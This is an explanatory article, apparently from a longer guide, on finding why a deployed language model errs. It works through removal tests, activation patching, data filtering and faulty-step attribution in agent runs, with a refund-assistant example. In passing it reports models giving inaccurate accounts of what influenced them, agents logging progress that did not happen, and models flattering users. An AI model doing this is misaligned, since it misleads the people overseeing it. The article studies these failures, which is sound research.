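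Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to catch such problems before training. They compared sparse autoencoder features in the accepted and rejected answers of Dolci, a newer Ai2 dataset, to predict which groups of features training would make more common. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in what changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for particular kinds of prompt. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one behavior that nobody would have written a test for. Models trained on the data learned to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

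Fixing what they found was harder. The most consistent method for restoring refusals was to subtract a penalty from the training reward $r$, equal to $\lambda$ times a score $s$ for the unwanted concept:

$$r' = r-\lambda s$$

In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this generally increased refusals of harmful requests and kept much of the accuracy that preference training had added. In a formatting test, suppressing one habit, such as bold text, had the side effect of reducing others, such as tables and emojis. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective than other signals but removed less of the habit. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to fix four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including flattering users who had nonsensical physics theories. The only statistically significant reduction was in made-up links, and it was partial.

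These experiments required the training data and the model from before the stage. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the paper, told Ai2 that the team could change one part of the pipeline and measure the effect instead of guessing which part was responsible.

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, activation differences, a language-model judge and influence functions. Influence functions estimate how much each training document shaped an answer, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains. Removing the top-ranked 10% generally worked no better than removing a random 10%. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't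 make the model use less bold text.

Refusal, the behaviour that Goodfire repaired in OLMo 2, was the exception. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the other behaviours, so Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them and that almost any assistant-style training elicits them. Their training run was small, and a full one might behave differently, but Goodfire's 63% isn't necessarily typical of what filtering can do.

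Rosser and Lee also ran a test in which they knew the cause, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples ranked highest by a probe of the model's internals cut this to 2.7%, while removing the 6,000 ranked highest by the judge, which read the text itself, cut it to zero.

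### Choosing a repair

For the refund assistant, the options look like this:

| Repair | Internal finding that would favour it | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: state when the old policy expired | patching at an expiry date shifts the preference to "14" | answers to other questions under the new wording |
| Retrieval: keep the old page out | restoring activations at the old page recovers most of the gap | questions that need the old page, such as those about last year's orders |
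| Filter: hold back suspicious answers | a probe flags errors in new refund chats | false alarms |
| Steering | a direction moves the gap in new chats far more than random directions of the same length | right answers and unrelated tasks |
| Fine-tuning | feed-forward layers favour "30" even when only the current page is present | other facts, and whether "30" returns after later training |
| Training data | "30" appeared after one training stage, and its activation difference matches certain examples | the same training with random examples removed |

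Splitting the logit gap into contributions can help the developer choose a fix. If heads reading the old page contribute +2.1 to the gap of 1.4, removing the page would change the gap to about −0.7. "14" would then be more likely than "30", but sampling would still produce "30" about a third of the time. The developer should remove the page and have the assistant take the most probable token, at least for numbers in policies.

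If those heads contribute only +0.4, removing the page would leave a gap of +1.0 and the assistant would still usually answer "30". A clearer prompt might overcome that gap, and if it doesn't, the developer can try fine-tuning next. Both estimates assume that the rest of the model would contribute the same amount without the old page, so the developer still has to rerun the chat.

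## When is evidence from outside the model enough?

A developer can test a new prompt or a cleaner search without looking inside the model, and can often find the cause of an error the same way. These tests require the exact prompt, the retrieved pages, every tool call with its result, the sampling settings, the model version, and enough reruns to tell a real change from chance.

More complete records make it easier to find where an agent's run failed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs of three agent systems and had a language-model agent look for the step where each run went wrong. It found the right step in 17% of runs when it could read only the system's outputs, and in 30% when it could also read the inputs to every step and the system's configuration. Hiding the inputs lowered accuracy more than hiding the configuration did.

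Reruns matter because identical inputs can produce different outputs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. Suppose the assistant answers "30" in 80% of runs, and an edit to the prompt lowers that to 50%. With five runs of each version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 29 percentage points, so the developer could easily miss the improvement. With 30 runs of each, the standard error is about 12 points. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompts and, as a sensible control, also reran all 354 original prompts unchanged, which showed how much the results vary when nothing is removed.

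### Removing one page at a time

A removal test deletes one passage, keeps everything else the same and measures how much the answer's probability changes. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, uses it to find the most influential document:

$$k=\arg\max_j\left|P(\text{answer}\mid q, D\setminus\{d_j\})-P(\text{answer}\mid q,D)\right|$$

Here $q$ is the question, $D$ is the full set of documents and $d_j$ is the document left out. The result $k$ is the document whose removal changes the probability most.

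In the refund case, the developer could replace each page in turn with neutral text of the same length, and then replace both:

| Pages in the prompt | Gap of "30" over "14" | Probability of "30" |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated and current | +1.4 | 80% |
| Current only | −2.6 | 7% |
| Outdated only | +3.0 | 95% |
| Neither | +0.8 | 69% |

Replacing the outdated page changes the probability by 73 points, about five times as much as replacing the current page (15 points). In logits, the change is only 2.5 times as large (4.0 against 1.6).

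These four runs mostly settle what caused the error. The first two, the failing and good runs from the patching example, already showed that the outdated page caused it, and the log had ruled out an unlucky draw at this step. The run with neither page shows that the model also leans towards "30" without a policy, presumably out of habit, but the current page alone is enough to overcome this.

It's harder to tell whether the assistant gives the current page too little weight. On its own, the current page moves the gap by 3.4 logits towards "14", but when the outdated page is there too, it moves the gap by only 1.6. If the two pages' effects added up, the gap would be 0.8 + 2.2 − 3.4 = −0.4, and the assistant would usually get the answer right. The actual gap is 1.8 logits higher, which favours the wrong answer. The developer can look for the reason from outside the model by swapping the pages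 or adding an expiry date. If neither helps, the developer needs internal signals to find out how the model combines the two pages.

Changing parts of a prompt, rather than removing them, can reveal causes that are hard to guess. Karvonen and colleagues traced one of Gemma-3-27B's coding mistakes to misleading parameter names. The model misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after `max` and `min` were renamed `a` and `b`. An AI agent proposed and ran the experiments for roughly $1–2 per investigation.

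### Where removal tests fall short

If two retrieved pages both give 30 days, removing only one may not change the model's answer. This is likely to happen in practice because repetition is persuasive. Naphade found that when every document opposed Llama-3.1-70B's initial view, the model changed its answer in 63% of cases if the documents were independent and in 70% if they were paraphrases of one another. The developer should therefore remove at once all the pages that make the same claim. Testing every group quickly becomes impractical, since ten pages can form 1,023 groups.

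A keep-only test, which prompts the model with only a chosen set of sentences, helps with duplicates. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) runs this test and then prompts the model with everything except those sentences. If one of the two outdated pages is enough to produce "30" on its own, the keep-only test will show it, even though removing that page didn't change the answer.

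Some inputs are hard to remove because taking them out can change the task itself. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the system prompt, the conversation history and a tool's output in the middle of an agent's run.

A removal test also measures whether the answer depends on the page, which is different from whether the model took the answer from it. If the model would output "30" from memory anyway, removing the page leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model did copy the number from the page. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the context. When both contained the answer, the probe attributed 87% of answers to the context, but its accuracy fell when the answer also appeared in an unrelated passage. For someone who only wants to know whether deleting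 the page will fix the answer, the removal test is more useful.

### Asking the model what swayed it

Asking the assistant which page led to "30" would take much less work. Naphade tested this approach in January 2026 on 200 disputed yes-or-no questions, each with about nine web documents that disagreed. Llama-3.1-70B had to name the document whose removal would change its decision most. Its choice matched the removal test on 26% of the questions.

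Guessing would be right about 11% of the time, so the model's choice contains some information. The scoring is also strict, because naming the second most influential document counts as a failure even if the top two had nearly equal effects. The removal test used as the reference may be imperfect too. The appendix includes a prompt for the model to output its probabilities as text, so the test may rest partly on those numbers. Still, a developer who removed only the document the model named would usually have missed the most influential one.

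Stronger models still have this problem. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, each with an answer suggested by the user. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but gave it at most once in four reruns without the suggestion.

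| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited other suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on influential and other suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66 for all eleven models, where guessing gives 0.50. GPT-5.5 did best, but its statements would still be hard to use. If a suggestion influenced 10 of 100 answers, GPT-5.5 would say that it did for 5 or 6 of them, but also for about 21 of the other 90, so roughly four in five of those statements would be wrong. The strongest models were difficult to sway. Claude Opus 5.5 had 126 influential cases, compared with 897 for Qwen3-8B.

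With retrieved passages, the small Qwen3-8B made the opposite error, crediting the passage in 65% of the cases where it didn't matter, as well as in 98% of those where it did. A shop's AI assistant may cite the returns policy simply because the policy is in the prompt, even if it didn't affect the answer.

Fine-tuning can help. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of removal tests, which raised its balanced accuracy on user suggestions from 0.49 to 0.86. When the prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, as it does in the refund case, the trained model reached only 0.75.

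Written reasoning isn't a dependable substitute. In the forecasting study, removing an article could change both the forecast and the reasoning, but the sizes of the two changes were only weakly correlated across 1,303 removals (rank correlation 0.215).

Asking about a known mistake adds another problem, because the question reveals which answer was wrong and the model can produce an explanation to fit. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) told six frontier models the correct answer to a question about authorship and asked them to explain their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 opened by thanking the user in 108 of its 114 explanations and often accused itself of stereotyping. The study treats such explanations as plausible text rather than a record of how the model reached its judgement. Counting phrases can't prove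 that an explanation is false, but the removal tests give good reason to doubt it. If the assistant blames the returns policy for "30", the developer can treat that as a suggestion to remove that page first.

### In an agent's run, find the faulty step first

Suppose the shop's assistant becomes an agent that can pay refunds. At step 4 it reads the outdated page and writes "refund period: 30 days" in its notes. At step 9 it checks a 20-day-old order against those notes, and at step 12 it pays the refund. A developer who patches activations at step 12 will find that the attention heads read the notes correctly and the decision follows from them, so the token worth inspecting is the "30" written at step 4.

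*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent can fail silently, so nothing in the run marks the step where it first went wrong. Later steps can look more suspicious than the original mistake because they build on it, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

The developer also has to decide what counts as the faulty step. Chen and colleagues choose the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. If step 10 was meant to catch outdated policies and let "30" through, they would blame step 10, because the run could still have recovered until then. Their expert annotators didn't always agree on the step at first. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

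Language models are unreliable at finding the faulty step in an agent's run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on short runs, which averaged 9 steps, and long runs, which averaged 29. The best closed models found the faulty step in 52% of the short runs and 39% of the long ones. The percentages suggest only 28 long runs, so the 39% figure is rough. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many guesses by a 7-billion-parameter model on long runs were more than 30 steps off.

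Internal signals can help find the faulty step in a run. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to score each step from the activation at its last token. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of short runs and 29% of long ones, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14% and 7%. This is a large gain for a small model, but the best closed models are still more accurate. A probe could also learn where in a run mistakes usually occur, so a developer should compare it with a rule that uses only the step number.

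The most direct check is to correct the suspected step and continue the run from there. In the example, the developer would change "30" to "14" in the notes and see whether the agent still pays. When Chen and colleagues let their agent rerun steps this way, its accuracy rose only from 30% to 33%, so the main difficulty was choosing which steps to test.

### Making the ordinary log easier to read

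Developers can find more problems in a log when a tool organises it for them. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems for *DiLLS*, a study presented at the CHI conference. All eight said it took a lot of mental effort to work out from long logs what the agents had done. The researchers then built a tool that summarises a run at three levels: the overall plans, the actions in each plan, and the individual operations with their raw logs.

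Twelve developers each examined two failed runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft. They had 20 minutes per run and used DiLLS for one run and a chronological log for the other.

| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Share of failures that all three people on a case reported | 20% | 58% |

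The differences in failures and confidence were statistically significant. The extra failures were mostly faulty plans and skipped actions, which are hard to notice when reading one message at a time.

However, the researchers had no correct diagnoses to compare these reports with, and nobody tried to repair the system. Participants may have agreed partly because DiLLS marked the same actions as failed for everyone. Those marks came partly from asking the agents about their own progress, which is risky because models are poor at reporting what influenced them. One participant noticed that the agents had recorded progress where there was none. The study is good evidence that a structured log helps people spot more possible failures, but it can't show that their added confidence was justified.

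### What internal signals add at the faulty step

Even at the right step, internal signals may explain only part of the failure. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent based on Qwen2.5-7B that had to choose from a list of actions on each page. In 33% of 2,071 actions, the agent invented one that wasn't on the list, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist.

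A probe predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80 before the model wrote anything. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions and disrupted 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering every action would fix about 574 invented actions and break about 98 valid ones, a much better balance than in the medical triage study. But a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect. Changing selected heads and feed-forward layers fixed at most 8.9% of the errors, and Aghzal and colleagues found no small set of components that explained them.

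They also couldn't build good pairs of runs for patching. Removing the valid action from the list made the model invent an action only 38% of the time, and once the two runs differed in one action, they had little in common.

The harness could handle this failure better than any probe. An invented action is by definition one that isn't on the list, so a few lines of code can detect every case and prompt the model to choose again. The code wouldn't explain why the model invents actions, and the second choice could still be poor, but so could a steered choice.

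### Can AI agents inspect the internals?

Much of internal inspection involves running many similar experiments, which seems well suited to an AI agent. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built one from Claude Opus 4.1. It could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, look up token positions, and write new prompts to test its ideas. The researchers gave it the parts of six circuits that earlier papers had identified, and it had to work out what each part did. It made about 14 tool calls per part.

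GPT-5 graded the agent's explanations by matching each to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent scored fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results once and couldn't run further experiments.

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons why a match doesn't prove real investigation. When they asked Claude about the well-known "John and Mary" circuit without giving it any results, it recalled the published explanation, including the numbers of individual heads. For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone. Some circuits also had very few possible answers, including one with only two groups of parts, where a random guess would be right about half the time.

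The published answers weren't always reliable either. An earlier paper had described one head as attending to the previous token, but the head gave that token its largest weight in only 42% of 150 ordinary texts. An agent that correctly reported this would have lost points.

To test whether the systems used their evidence, the researchers mixed the tool results with shuffled ones. Scores hardly fell until the shuffled share exceeded 70%, then dropped sharply. The systems therefore relied on the results to some extent, but at lower noise levels they could have been either using the remaining real results or remembering the answer. A developer can run a similar check by giving an agent shuffled activations from a failed chat. If the agent still names the same attention head as the cause, its diagnosis didn't come from the activations.

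Models newer than Claude Opus 4.1 have had trouble as well. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, activation-reading tools failed to help agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a night of work by Claude Fable 5 on the prompts and settings made no difference. Barez and colleagues cite this result and call the problem an open challenge. The agents in the Karvonen study could read activations but not change them, so the result doesn't rule out gains from patching. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that agents improved feature labels in Gemma-2 models by testing competing explanations. For now, an agent is probably more useful for running removal tests, whose results anyone can check by rerunning the prompt.

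### An order of work for a deployed model

None of these studies compared whole debugging procedures, so the following order is a judgement from the evidence and not a tested method.

1. Reproduce the failure. Rerun the saved prompt with the same settings and model version, about 30 times if token probabilities aren't available. If the error doesn't return, look for an edited page or a model update.
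2. Compare it with the most similar run that went well. Check the pages, tool results, settings and version before anything else. For an agent, find the step where the runs first differ in a way that matters, and correct it to see whether the run recovers.
3. Remove suspected passages one at a time, then in groups. Confirm the result on new chats, because one customer's prompt may be unusual.
4. Inspect the internals if the first three steps leave open a question whose answer would change the repair.

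In the refund case, the shop can usually stop after the third step and delete the old page. But it may have to keep both pages because last year's orders still fall under the old policy. If neither swapping the pages nor adding dates helps, it is worth tracing the 1.8-logit drop that occurs when both pages are present.

To inspect a model's internals, the developer also needs to be able to record its internal signals and needs a specific wrong token to investigate. A closely matched run without the error helps too. The failure should be common or serious enough to justify the work, and the developer should be able to act on the result by retraining or steering the model, or at least by choosing a different prompt or model.

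An open model is a doubtful substitute for a closed one at this stage. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared models on yes-or-no questions about short texts and found that they agreed less on which sentences mattered than on the answers. The score for agreement on what mattered was 0.45 when the paper removed whole sentences and 0.17 when it removed single words.

Internal signals are sometimes worth using earlier. A live assistant may need a warning before it sends an answer, when there's no time for 30 reruns, and a probe or a token probability can provide one. A fine-tuner may also find that the model still answers "30" with every policy page removed. Since no passage can then be the cause, comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning is a reasonable next step.
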